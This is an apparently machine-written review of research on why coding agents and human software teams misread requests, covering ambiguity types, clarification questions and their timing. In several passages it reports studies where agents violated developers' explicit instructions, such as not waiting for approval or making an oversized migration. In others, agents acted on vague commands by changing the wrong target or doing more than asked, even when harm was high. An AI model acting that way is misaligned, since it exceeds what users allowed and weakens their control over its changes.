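A benchmark uses tests to judge an agent's work, so it can detect failures without a user's complaint. For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 bug reports and feature requests for which the developers of 31 public software projects had already accepted solutions. They ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on each task twice with each of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents received the original request and the code from before the solution, and had to finish without human feedback. On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks.

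To find out where the other runs went wrong, the researchers reconstructed what a developer would have needed to know beyond the written request. One task is a bug report for the data tool OpenRefine, which strips spaces from the ends of values when importing tab-separated files, even if the user has switched trimming off. The reconstruction adds that the fix must not change how comma-separated files are imported, a requirement missing from the bug report. Each task has about 4.5 such unstated points on average. GPT-5.4 drafted them from the project's records and the accepted solution, and two of the researchers reviewed them.

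GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each failed run with the reference and assigned the failure to requirements, planning, coding or another cause such as a timeout. Requirement failures were the most common kind for most combinations of agent and model, at 24.5–46.0% of runs. Coding failures made up 7.4–37.4% and planning failures 5.5–17.8%.

These percentages are shares of all runs, including successful ones, so they understate how much of the failure began with requirements. Claude Code with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model solved 39.3% of its tasks and failed on requirements in 40.5% of runs, which is about two thirds of its failures. Codex with the same model solved 40.5% and failed on requirements in 26.4%, or 44% of its failures. The software around a model therefore seems to affect where its runs go wrong, even when it barely changes how many succeed.

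The method of classifying failures favours requirements as the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which it departed from the reference, so a run that missed a requirement and also contained a coding error counted as a requirement failure. Its choice matched the human consensus in 46 of 50 sampled cases, which suggests that it applied the rule well. However, the rule doesn't show that the missed requirement alone would have made the run fail.

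This study also defines "requirement" broadly, to include how the code should be organised, what its parts should be called and what each piece of data means, as well as what the user wants. Zhou and colleagues found that all three agents were most reliable on the intent and scope of the request. Claude Code picked up only 54.2% of the points about code structure, and Codex 42.0%. Some of those points might reflect one developer's preferences, and the tests can reflect such preferences too. Many of the requirement failures were probably failures to work out something the request had left unsaid, which few people would call misreading.

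### Why developers say they step in

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked people who use coding agents why they intervene while one is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than requested (51%). Fewer selected an agent being about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%).

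The researchers recruited the final sample of 203 respondents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. They had received 583 submissions and excluded the rest, mostly because they were incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast. They didn't aim for a representative sample of developers. Nearly two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, and half used agents every day.

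Almost every question was optional, and each percentage is a share of the people who gave a valid answer to that question. The paper doesn't give the exact number who answered the question about intervening, but it was at least 196. Only about 116 people (57%) said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed, so the question wasn't limited to them.

Respondents could select several reasons and weren't reporting how often each occurred, so the 65% is the share of developers who named misunderstanding as a reason, not the share of interventions it caused. The wording also combines two problems, because an agent can understand the task and still head in the wrong direction, for example by looking for a bug in the wrong file.

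The reasons that Wu and colleagues report don't include the agent simply ignoring an instruction, though the one about files it shouldn't touch is the closest. That absence may explain why misunderstanding ranks first in the survey while violated constraints rank first in the transcripts.

### How the agents compare with human teams

Missing information causes trouble for both software teams and AI agents. The requirement failures in *SWE-RPG* resemble the disputes over unwritten requirements on Project X, and many of the misreadings in the transcripts began with a request that left something open. The Project X team could talk to its client, but the agents in *SWE-RPG* had no such opportunity. Even in ordinary use, Claude Code asks for clarification in only about 3% of turns, according to *SWE-chat*.

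Work by people or agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with misunderstanding the request. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 agent-written fixes that developers rejected. The most common problem was that the fix had become less relevant over time, as with the insurance application that arrived after the company had stopped selling the product. Poor implementation came second, and ambiguous or unmet requirements were among the other reasons.

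The human and agent figures for misreading can't be compared directly. The Project X issues were serious defects that testers found at the end of a failed project, whereas the agent figure of 26.95% is a share of complaints during sessions that mostly lasted a few messages. A developer who corrects the agent at once may prevent the kind of defect that the Project X testers reported.

The large share of violated constraints is a bigger problem for treating agents like human teams. None of the studies of human teams found that builders often knew what the client wanted and did something else, but the largest group of complaints about coding agents is that they violated the developer's explicit instructions.

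Evidence that does not rely on complaints offers some support for this. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared instructions in context files, which developers use to give an agent standing rules for a project, with the changes that agents submitted. Agents complied with the average instruction about testing 49.2% of the time, and they followed instructions about implementation details significantly more often. The researchers could check the typical instruction against only three changes, so the rate for any single instruction is very uncertain.

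The 38.33% may still exaggerate the difference from human builders. Tang and colleagues count failure to follow a literal instruction as a violation, so the figure could include cases where an agent misread a clear sentence. Many of the violated instructions were about how the agent should work, such as reusing an existing to-do list or waiting for approval before marking a task as done. Clients rarely give contractors such detailed orders, and a study of defects in the finished software would not record whether the contractor obeyed them. Other violations did change the product, such as the oversized database migration.

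## How a request comes to be misread, and how to find the doubtful places

People and coding agents both go wrong when a request leaves something open. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), the handbook behind the Project X checklist, takes its account of the causes from Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, two earlier writers on requirements. Some ambiguity comes from information the client never supplied, and some from the client's wording. It leads to a misreading when the reader settles on the wrong meaning, usually without noticing that there was another.

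### What the client leaves out

Gause and Weinberg give the example of a client who asks for a way to protect a small group of people from the hostile elements of their environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all meet the request, because the client hasn't mentioned cost, size, weight or materials, or described the environment. The wording is also ambiguous, since "small group" could mean five people or a hundred.

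Real clients leave out less than this, but they often omit a fact because it seems self-evident, so they have trouble noticing the gap. In the shop example, suppose the accountant keeps the books by the date payment arrives. If the owner and accountant have worked together for ten years, the owner may take "last month's orders" to mean orders paid for last month, though nobody else would read it that way.

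Large organisations have the same trouble. Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell interviewed nine practitioners for *Requirements Are Slipping Through the Gaps* at a company of about 5,000 people, where the requirements contained many special terms that made sense only to readers who knew the context. All nine linked the communication gaps to the size of the company and its product, and one said that nobody there knew everything the product could do. Some also said that people in different roles worked on a requirement at different times, so whoever could have explained it might have moved on.

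A client can also leave out a requirement without knowing it exists. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical shop whose checkout keeps timing out, and whose owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will therefore charge customers twice.

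Liu and colleagues also read 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* and found that 56% of the initial instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. Users later added useful requirements, and an agent could have inferred 52% of them from the project itself. It would have needed someone to tell it the rest.

Agents often miss requirements they could have found in the project. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the project's code, records or behaviour reveal every missing requirement. The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the models received a partial instruction instead of a full one. Some of that drop comes from the design of the test, because the partial instruction covered at most two of a task's five requirements and often none. But many of the agents that failed never opened the record that would have shown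 them what was missing, or didn't use evidence that their own test runs had printed.

### Words and sentences with several meanings

Berry and colleagues sort ambiguous wording into four broad classes, which can overlap. The examples below come from their handbook and from *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001).

| Class | Example | Competing readings |
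|---|---|---|
| Lexical: a word has several meanings | "the alarm is turned off" | Silence the alarm that is sounding, or stop the system from raising alarms |
| Syntactic: the grammar allows two structures | "show the weather for the next 24 hours" | Show a forecast, or display the current weather for a day |
| Semantic: words such as "all" and "a" combine in two ways | "All sections have a hallway" | One shared hallway, or one for each section |
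| Pragmatic: the meaning depends on the context | "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze" | Before the roads freeze, or before the trucks do |

The position of a small word such as "only" can make a requirement ambiguous. *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) gives the example of a spam filter that "only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam". This could mean that the filter marks spam without deleting it, or that it leaves all other e-mail unmarked.

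Vagueness is a different problem. A vague word has borderline cases that no investigation will settle, such as whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. The "reasonable time frame" that caused the dispute on Project X was vague in this sense. Some details, however, can be left open without harm. Someone who says "Sue is visiting her cousin" leaves the cousin's sex open, but the listener can understand the sentence without knowing it. The shop owner's request leaves the name of the export file open in the same way.

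Most readers will interpret the sentence about the trucks correctly because they know that trucks don't usually freeze. Kamsties and colleagues therefore worry less about grammar than about ambiguities that depend on knowledge of the project or the business. One requirements document contained four purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on context. For example, "Generate a dial tone" is clear to engineers working within one country but ambiguous in an international telephone system, because national standards conflict.

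### Settling on one meaning without noticing

Berry and colleagues call it unconscious disambiguation when a reader assumes the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Gause, an experienced consultant, ranks it among the five most important sources of requirements failure. The ranking is his judgment rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is easy to demonstrate.

One specification required pumps to shut off if the water level in a tank remained above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The engineers took this to mean that the pumps should shut off only if the level never dipped below 100 metres during that time. But the tank had waves. If they made the level swing between 99 and 107 metres every second, the pumps would keep running even though the average level was about 103 metres. The rule could also have referred to the mean level, the median, or the root mean square,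 a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. Berry and colleagues think the root mean square was the right reading.

They also admit that they missed the ambiguity themselves and made the same assumption as the engineers, because they didn't know about the waves. In still water, all four readings give the same result. They were writing a handbook on ambiguity, so care with language is evidently not enough to catch this kind of ambiguity.

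Translating the request into a more exact form doesn't help either. Kamsties and colleagues warn that if an engineer misreads an ambiguous sentence while converting it into a formal notation, the specification will be unambiguously wrong. The client's experts often can't read the notation well enough to catch the mistake. Code is also a formal notation, and a coding agent has to choose one reading of the request to write any.

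A language model can also write code that follows one reading without mentioning any other, though it is hard to say whether the model is "unaware" of the alternatives. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle ambiguity, using 419 tasks made by deleting details from programming problems. One problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Across six models, more reasoning before answering improved the code but made little difference to how well the models identified ambiguities. Telling an agent to think harder is therefore unlikely to replace a search for ambiguities.

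### When ambiguity is harmless

Chantree and colleagues (2006) call an ambiguity innocuous if people resolve it in the same way, and nocuous if different readers resolve it differently. On this view, ambiguity depends on both the text and the particular group reading it, so a sentence that is innocuous within a team can become nocuous once a contractor joins.

Some evidence suggests that innocuous ambiguities are common. In an experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, people who translated requirements into a specification language interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. In *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, Ribeiro (2016) searched three industrial specifications for ambiguities that had survived earlier inspections and found about one for every 15 pages. The chief requirements engineer on each project reviewed those that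 seemed most likely to do harm. None had caused expensive damage, apparently because the engineers had all settled on the same meaning. Ribeiro concluded that not looking for them would have been the cheapest course on these three projects.

But readers can agree and still be wrong. The pump engineers all read the rule the same way, and the handbook gives the same reading, so an observer who compared only those readings would have called the ambiguity innocuous. Chantree's distinction helps us decide what to worry about only if the readers include someone who knows what the client needs. Ribeiro's result has a similar weakness, because the chief engineers who judged the damage had worked on the projects and might have shared any mistaken assumption.

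### Queensland Health's payroll

The payroll system of Queensland Health, an Australian state's health department, is an expensive example of a contractor starting work without a full account of what the client needed. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* (Chesterman, 2013) traces the project to a 2002 programme to centralise services such as payroll across the state government. The programme was based on the assumption that departments could adopt uniform business rules and then share the same software.

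According to GovTechReview's *Qld Health payroll report slams worst-ever IT project*, Queensland appointed IBM as prime contractor in December 2007 for a planned A$98 million project. One of its first tasks was to replace Queensland Health's ageing payroll system, LATTICE, by 31 July 2008. That left less than eight months to learn how the department paid its staff, then build and test the replacement. Newman (2013), the state premier who presented Chesterman's report to parliament, gave the payroll system's original price as A$6.194 million.

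The project's scope was badly defined from the start. Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* reports that in June 2010 the state's Auditor-General blamed the poor scoping, along with weak governance. Business News Australia's *Dissecting a Disaster* says in its account of the inquiry that the government had not adequately told IBM what the health payroll system had to do. The two sides could therefore agree on a document while the state expected a system that would pay its health workers correctly and IBM worked from an incomplete description of what that involved. The missing details were probably routine to the payroll staff who applied them every fortnight, and so easy to leave out.

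The gap showed before the launch, when problems came up in user acceptance testing, in which the people who will use a system try it out. Chesterman treats those tests as one of several opportunities to put the system right. The project was still going through a "rescoping" in 2009. The system nevertheless went live on 14 March 2010, and problems continued in the first pay runs. The launch came more than nineteen months after the date planned in 2007, although Chesterman describes the delay as two and a half years.

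The Queensland Government's *Health Payroll Commission of Inquiry announced* put the total cost at A$1.25 billion or more. The estimate came from a government whose political rivals had run the project, but other figures are close to it. *Queensland Health Payroll System Failure Report* (2013), a blog post about the inquiry, puts the cost of the extra manual processing required by the failed system at A$1.2 billion over eight years.

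Neither figure can be attributed to misunderstanding alone, because Chesterman also criticised how the state chose its contractor, and devoted long chapters to contract management, the decision to go live and the later settlement with IBM. Better scoping might have prevented much of the trouble, but a committee searching the scope document for vague words would probably have missed the worst gaps. To find them, it would have needed payroll staff to compare the document with what they did every fortnight.

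### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The requirement was clear in the case of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, although its loss looks like another misunderstanding. On 23 September 1999, the spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere instead of going into orbit. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reported that one team had used English units, such as pounds, while the other used metric units for a key operation.

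According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the software produced the thruster data in pound-seconds even though the written interface specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so navigators who took the numbers as metric underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

A search for ambiguous wording would have found nothing here, because "newton-seconds" has one meaning. The programmers may not have known about the requirement or may have overlooked it, and clearer wording alone would not have fixed either problem. Someone needed to compare the software's output with the specification. In *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter* (1999), Tom Gavin, a senior manager at the laboratory, says that its checks and balances should have caught the error. Navigators also had a warning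 in the week before arrival, when they calculated that the spacecraft might pass 150 to 170 kilometres above Mars, well below the planned 226 kilometres.

### Searching a request for doubtful places

Asking readers whether a request is ambiguous achieves little. Kamsties and colleagues point out that the main problem with ambiguity is being unaware of it, so a reader who has settled on one meaning will honestly answer no. It is more useful to have people write something down that others can compare.

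The first step is to mark the places where a second meaning is likely. *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications* (Tjong, 2008) lists suspect words, including "all", "any", "and", "or", "unless", "only", "it", "they" and plural nouns. Searching for these words is easy but will also turn up many harmless sentences. For programming work, Fang and colleagues' ten types of ambiguity make a better checklist, since they include undefined terms, ranges, units, rounding, the order of operations, and what to do when there is no valid answer.

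For a short request, it can be enough to check for vague words, boundaries, exceptions and unnamed actors. In "an export of last month's orders for the accountant", the vague word is "orders", which could include unpaid orders or mean only completed sales. The builder also needs to know which clock to use for the start and end of "last month". A specification for aircraft displays had a similar boundary problem with "up to 12", which might or might not include the twelfth aircraft. The request mentions no exceptions, but cancelled orders are an obvious candidate. It also doesn't specify whether the owner, the accountant or an automatic process will produce the file next month.

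Next, two people read the request separately and each write down what they think it means. They should not discuss it first, because whoever speaks first may pass on an assumption to the other. Kamsties and colleagues call this use of several readers the most effective way to find ambiguity. They consider it practical only for small sets of requirements, but most requests to a coding agent are small enough.

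Finally, the readers compare their answers and take any difference to the client. Tjong, Hartley and Berry, in *Extended Disambiguation Rules for Requirements Specifications*, recommend asking the client about any ambiguity detected, because the person who found it may otherwise settle it by guessing.

No search of this kind finds everything. The software author Alan Davis proposed asking ten people to interpret a sentence and calling it ambiguous if their interpretations differ, but Berry and colleagues note that an eleventh person might still find another. In experiments with students at two German universities, Kamsties and colleagues had teams of three reviewers spend a total of 4.5 hours on a document. The teams found 18% of the ambiguities with a general checklist and 25% with one adapted to the type of system. People who translated the requirements into a specification language noticed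 only 9%. These percentages are low, but readers need to find only the ambiguities that would lead to a wrong result, and they can start with the parts of the request where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Five orders and five totals

Readers may agree on a paraphrase such as "all orders from the previous month" and still mean different things by it. Their disagreement is more likely to show when each has to calculate a number. Suppose the owner gives both readers the following five orders and asks each for the total that belongs in the export.

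| Order | Placed | Paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 February | 12 February | €100 |
| B (later cancelled) | 20 February | 20 February | €200 |
| C | 1 March, 00:30 local time | 1 March, 00:30 local time | €50 |
| D | 3 March | 3 March | €300 |
| E | 31 January | 2 February | €400 |

Order C was placed at 12:30 a.m. shop time, when it was still 28 February in UTC, the international time standard many databases use. The owner made the request on 10 March. Each row below leaves out the cancelled order unless noted.

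| Reading of "last month's orders" | Orders counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in February, local time | A | €100 |
| Placed in February, including cancelled orders | A, B | €300 |
| Placed in February, UTC | A, C | €150 |
| Placed in the last 30 days | A, C, D | €450 |
| Paid in February, local time | A, E | €500 |

The accountant wants the last total, €500. The first total follows what is probably the most natural reading of the words, but it is €400 too low.

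A builder has to choose between February and the last thirty days, between order date and payment date, and between local time and UTC, and has to decide whether to include cancelled orders. These four choices give sixteen combinations, and a program could implement any of them without a coding error. For these five orders, the sixteen combinations produce ten different totals.

If one reader answers €100 and the other €300, they will quickly see that they disagree about cancelled orders. But two outsiders could both answer €100, because nothing in the wording suggests payment dates. They would both be wrong, as the pump engineers were when they agreed on the wrong rule. The accountant should therefore be one of the readers, and should work out a total before seeing anyone else's.

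Which disagreements the exercise reveals also depends on the orders chosen. Without order C, nobody would notice a disagreement about the clock. Even with all five orders, readers who count the last thirty days get €450 whether they use order dates or payment dates, so a disagreement about which date to use would stay hidden.

### Whether runs of one model can act as independent readers

An owner who works alone may not have two people to ask, but can quickly and cheaply give the request and the five orders to a model ten times in separate sessions. ClarifyGPT, one of the research tools that Fang and colleagues discuss, works similarly. It has a model write several programs from the same request and treats differences in their behaviour as a sign of ambiguity.

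The difficulty is that the runs may share a default reading. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and each reader independently chooses the less common one with probability *p*. The chance that *n* readers disagree is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in five would choose the less common meaning, two people will disagree 32% of the time, and ten people 89% of the time. If a model chooses it in only one run out of fifty, ten runs will disagree just 18% of the time. In this invented case, ten runs of the model are less likely to expose the ambiguity than two people. The real rate will vary with the model and the request, and the owner can't know it beforehand.

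Kamsties and colleagues saw a version of this problem in the language-processing tools of 2001. Some tools chose default interpretations to avoid flooding users with possible ambiguities. A wrong default was in effect an unconscious misinterpretation made by the tool, and the user had to detect it.

Disagreement between runs is still useful. If seven runs return €100 and three return €300, the owner has learned with little effort that the request doesn't settle what to do about cancelled orders, unless the three runs made a mistake. Ten answers of €100 are much weaker evidence that the request is clear, because a strong default could also produce them.

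The owner can try to make the readings less alike by using models from different companies, although these may have learned similar habits from similar text. The owner can also ask a single run for every plausible reading, with a total for each, which at least produces alternatives. The most promising option is probably to give the runs different information, for example by giving one of them last year's export or the accountant's e-mails. With the e-mails, a run may arrive at €500, while a run given only the request would have to guess that payment dates matter to reach that figure.

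## Asking questions before the work starts

When two readers disagree about a request, or one finds a gap in it, the simplest remedy is to ask the client. Requirements engineers usually do this in an elicitation interview, where an analyst tries to find out what the client needs. When the builder is a coding agent, the agent has to ask the questions, and the client is the person who gave it the work.

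### How analysts question clients

An analyst can follow a prepared list of questions or hold an open conversation. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) warns that a fixed list can shut out new ideas, while an open conversation can miss important topics. Many analysts therefore prepare some questions and leave room to depart from them. *LLMREI* (2025), a paper on using language models as interviewers, describes this as a reasonable balance.

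Ferrari and colleagues studied what goes wrong in these conversations and, according to *LLMREI*, distinguished four types of ambiguity: general ambiguity, multiple understandings, incorrect disambiguation and correct disambiguation. Incorrect disambiguation is probably the hardest to fix with a follow-up question, because the analyst, like the pump engineers, doesn't know there is anything to ask.

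Ambiguity can also help an interview by bringing out tacit knowledge, what a client knows but doesn't think to mention. If the analyst is puzzled by "last month's orders" and asks how the accountant decides which month an order belongs to, the shop owner may explain that the books go by payment date.

Follow-up questions can clear up an ambiguity, check something the client said, or explore an unexpected topic. But the analyst has to think of them while listening and taking notes, so some will only come to mind afterwards. In the experiment in *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (2022), each analyst therefore did two interviews. The analysts prepared questions from a short description of a system for running a summer camp, then interviewed someone playing the customer, who had studied about 50 requirements for the system. Afterwards they reviewed their notes and the recording,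 wrote more questions, and interviewed the customer again.

A client can also answer a question honestly and still leave out what the analyst needed. In *Model-driven system development* (2011), a participant who ran his own software business complained that the researchers playing the client were "hiding some information all the time". He had asked them about exceptional behaviour, and they hadn't mentioned the records of workers and engineers because they didn't consider those exceptional. To avoid this, he later switched to questions that began "Is it correct that...?", which let the client check his assumptions.

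### What questions added in SWE-Clar

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can question a client well enough to build what the client needs. Its 100 tasks came from real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. The software had to run without the client's own accounts, and automatic tests had to be able to judge it, which excluded design work.

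Each task began with an incomplete request and some files. The agent could read the files and question a simulated client, played by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the complete requirements. Luna also checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. The agent could ask any number of questions and decided when to stop.

The researchers then started two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent built the software without further help and passed the task only if the software passed every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answered questions about the requirements (512 across all tasks), and Luna graded the answers against a reference. The runs had to be separate because a question such as which cancellations qualify for a refund could alert the agent to a rule it had missed.

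To measure what the conversation added, Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models with no client to ask, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

| What the agent had to work from | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and files only | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
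| Request, files and the client's answers | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

The tests probably exaggerate how badly agents guess without a client to ask. To test different programs in the same way, the researchers had to set how each program starts, what input it accepts and what output it produces. An agent with nobody to ask could work out what the client wanted and still fail because it chose a different output format. But a freelancer's client may also need a particular format, so some of these failures might matter in real work too.

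The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end, the client had fully disclosed on average only 33.6% to 53.7% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model and excluding conversations of unusual length. Agents could work out some of the rest from the files, but Luna's success rate rose from 49% to 75% when it had all the requirements, which suggests that better questions would have helped. The remaining 25% of tasks failed even with complete requirements, so questions could not have prevented those failures.

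GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of the nine models, at 67%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 63%. With 100 tasks, a four-point gap could easily be chance. Astra had also helped write the tasks, questions and tests, which might have given it an advantage, although two human reviewers checked that the materials were consistent.

In the separate question-and-answer run, an agent's answers about a requirement helped predict whether its code would pass the tests for it. When an agent answered a question correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86.3% to 91.3% of the time, depending on the model. The range was 73.0% to 88.2% after incomplete answers and 33.9% to 68.4% after incorrect ones. An incorrect answer is therefore a useful warning, though some requirements may be hard both to explain and to build.

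A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct code either. In one task, Luna correctly said that the program should report an error if it received malformed historical data. But the code it wrote converted an invalid empty input into a valid empty list and returned an empty result with no error. Asking the client more questions would not have prevented this, because Luna had already stated the rule correctly.

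### What agents do when nobody tells them to ask

Li and colleagues instructed their agents to ask about anything unclear. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do with less encouragement to ask. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write vaguer versions of 500 well-specified reports of software problems, often leaving out the error messages and code samples. GPT-4o also played a user who had the full report.

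When their instructions required them to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the vague tasks than when they had no user to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. Without an explicit instruction to ask, the models almost never did.

The researchers then gave each model a mix of full and vague reports to see whether it could tell which ones called for a question. The table shows how often the models failed to ask about a vague report and how often they asked about a full one.

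| Model | Told it may ask: missed | Told it may ask: needless | Told asking is critical: missed | Told asking is critical: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

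Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 on both counts, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask less. Qwen never asked. A sentence in the instructions can help, but its effect depends on the model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing what is missing.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer agents on tasks where a wrong guess can do damage. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, covers 69 kinds of task in running live software, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies its target, and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents worked in sealed test environments and had permission to act without confirmation.

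In the paper, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required. The abstract applies this range to all runs, but the introduction limits it to runs in which the agent acted, and the detailed results confirm the introduction's version. For example, Codex with the Codex-5.1-mini model acted safely in 15.5% of all runs and crossed a boundary in 32.6%, so it acted in 48.1%, and 32.6 is 67.8% of 48.1. Across the five combinations of agent and model, 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs crossed a boundary.

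Neither range estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately made nearly all of the instructions vague. The comparisons between versions are more informative. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were safe when the instruction named its target exactly, but only 8.6% were safe when it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often when the potential for harm was high (64.0%) as when it was low (65.5%).

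Claude Code with the Claude Haiku 4.5 model ended 44.5% of its runs with a question, while OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%. The software around the model also mattered, since Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it, but they did not test this. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, probably because a choice between three branches is easy to turn into a question. An agent has less to ask about when the purpose is vague, so the user may have to bring up the purpose.

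### Whether late answers cost more

The traditional argument for asking early is that mistakes become much more expensive to fix as a project goes on. Barry Boehm made this case in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, using data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. In one widely copied version of his figures, fixing a requirements error costs 1 unit straight away, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Boehm also published data suggesting a much gentler rise on small projects, though people quote it less often.

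In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to Boehm's book or related work. One NASA report listed nine "studies" in support, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and several of the others were invented examples.

Menzies and colleagues tested Boehm's claim that defects take longer to resolve the more stages they wait through, using 171 projects completed between 2006 and 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes, along with the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. In the overwhelming majority of comparisons, defects that had waited through more stages did not take significantly longer to resolve. The researchers suggest that Boehm's effect may be specific to the era of punched cards, when changing a program was much slower.

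Their result applies more to defects in general than to misread requirements. They counted every correction to a finished piece of work, including spelling mistakes, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. At least 81 of the projects started at the design stage, so those projects offer little evidence about mistakes in requirements. The data stops before delivery, so it leaves out misreadings that clients discover themselves. All the teams used the same management method, with regular reviews and inspections, which may have kept problems found late small. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed this method, which they disclose in the paper.

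So Boehm's multiplier of 50 is a poor guide to a small modern project, and Menzies' result doesn't show that late questions are harmless. A better guide for a particular request is how much work would depend on the doubtful point. If the shop owner's export uses order date instead of payment date, the fix may take one line of code, but it could take weeks if a whole accounting system assumes the wrong date.

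### How early an agent needs the answer

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the timing of clarification affects AI agents. They removed a necessary piece of information from each of 84 tasks, then supplied it when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through a run of typical length. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment tested when an answer is useful, not whether an agent would think to ask.

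The paper's best-known result is that clarifying the goal, meaning what the agent is supposed to deliver, "loses nearly all value after 10% of execution", according to the abstract. That finding comes from one set of short tasks, MCP-Atlas, in which agents used online tools and typically took 6 to 20 actions. The results on the coding tasks, from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, look quite different. The numbers below are the proportion of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

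| When the agent learned the goal | Short tool tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Even on the short tasks, an answer at 30% kept about a quarter of the benefit it had at 10%. On the coding tasks, an answer at 90% still did far better than none. This makes sense if an agent can go back and change its code, whereas a short task may be nearly over before the agent can change course. The columns are based on only 18 and 21 combinations of task and model, so the ups and downs in the second probably mean little. A third set of tasks, based on office work, showed no reliable effect of timing on goals, partly because the agents failed most of the tasks.

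Agents still waste work when answers arrive late. On the coding tasks, they took about 10 unnecessary actions before an answer that arrived 90% of the way through, and fewer than one before an answer that arrived 10% of the way through. Agents left to choose when to ask also tended to ask late. Each model ran 100 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of them, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, with the first coming 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash asked in none.

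*SWE-Clar* offers stronger support for asking before coding. It repeated the experiment with Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, but let them alternate between asking questions and coding. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM's from 39% to 13%. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end, even though they could have asked every question at the start. One possible explanation in the paper is that the agents mixed up old assumptions and new answers.

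These two studies can be reconciled, since Gulati's agents received the missing fact whether or not they would have asked for it. An agent that begins coding early may fill the gaps with assumptions and never think to ask. If so, a separate questioning stage helps mainly by making the agent look for gaps before it settles on an answer. No one has tested this directly, but a user can easily try it by telling the agent not to change any files until it has asked its questions.

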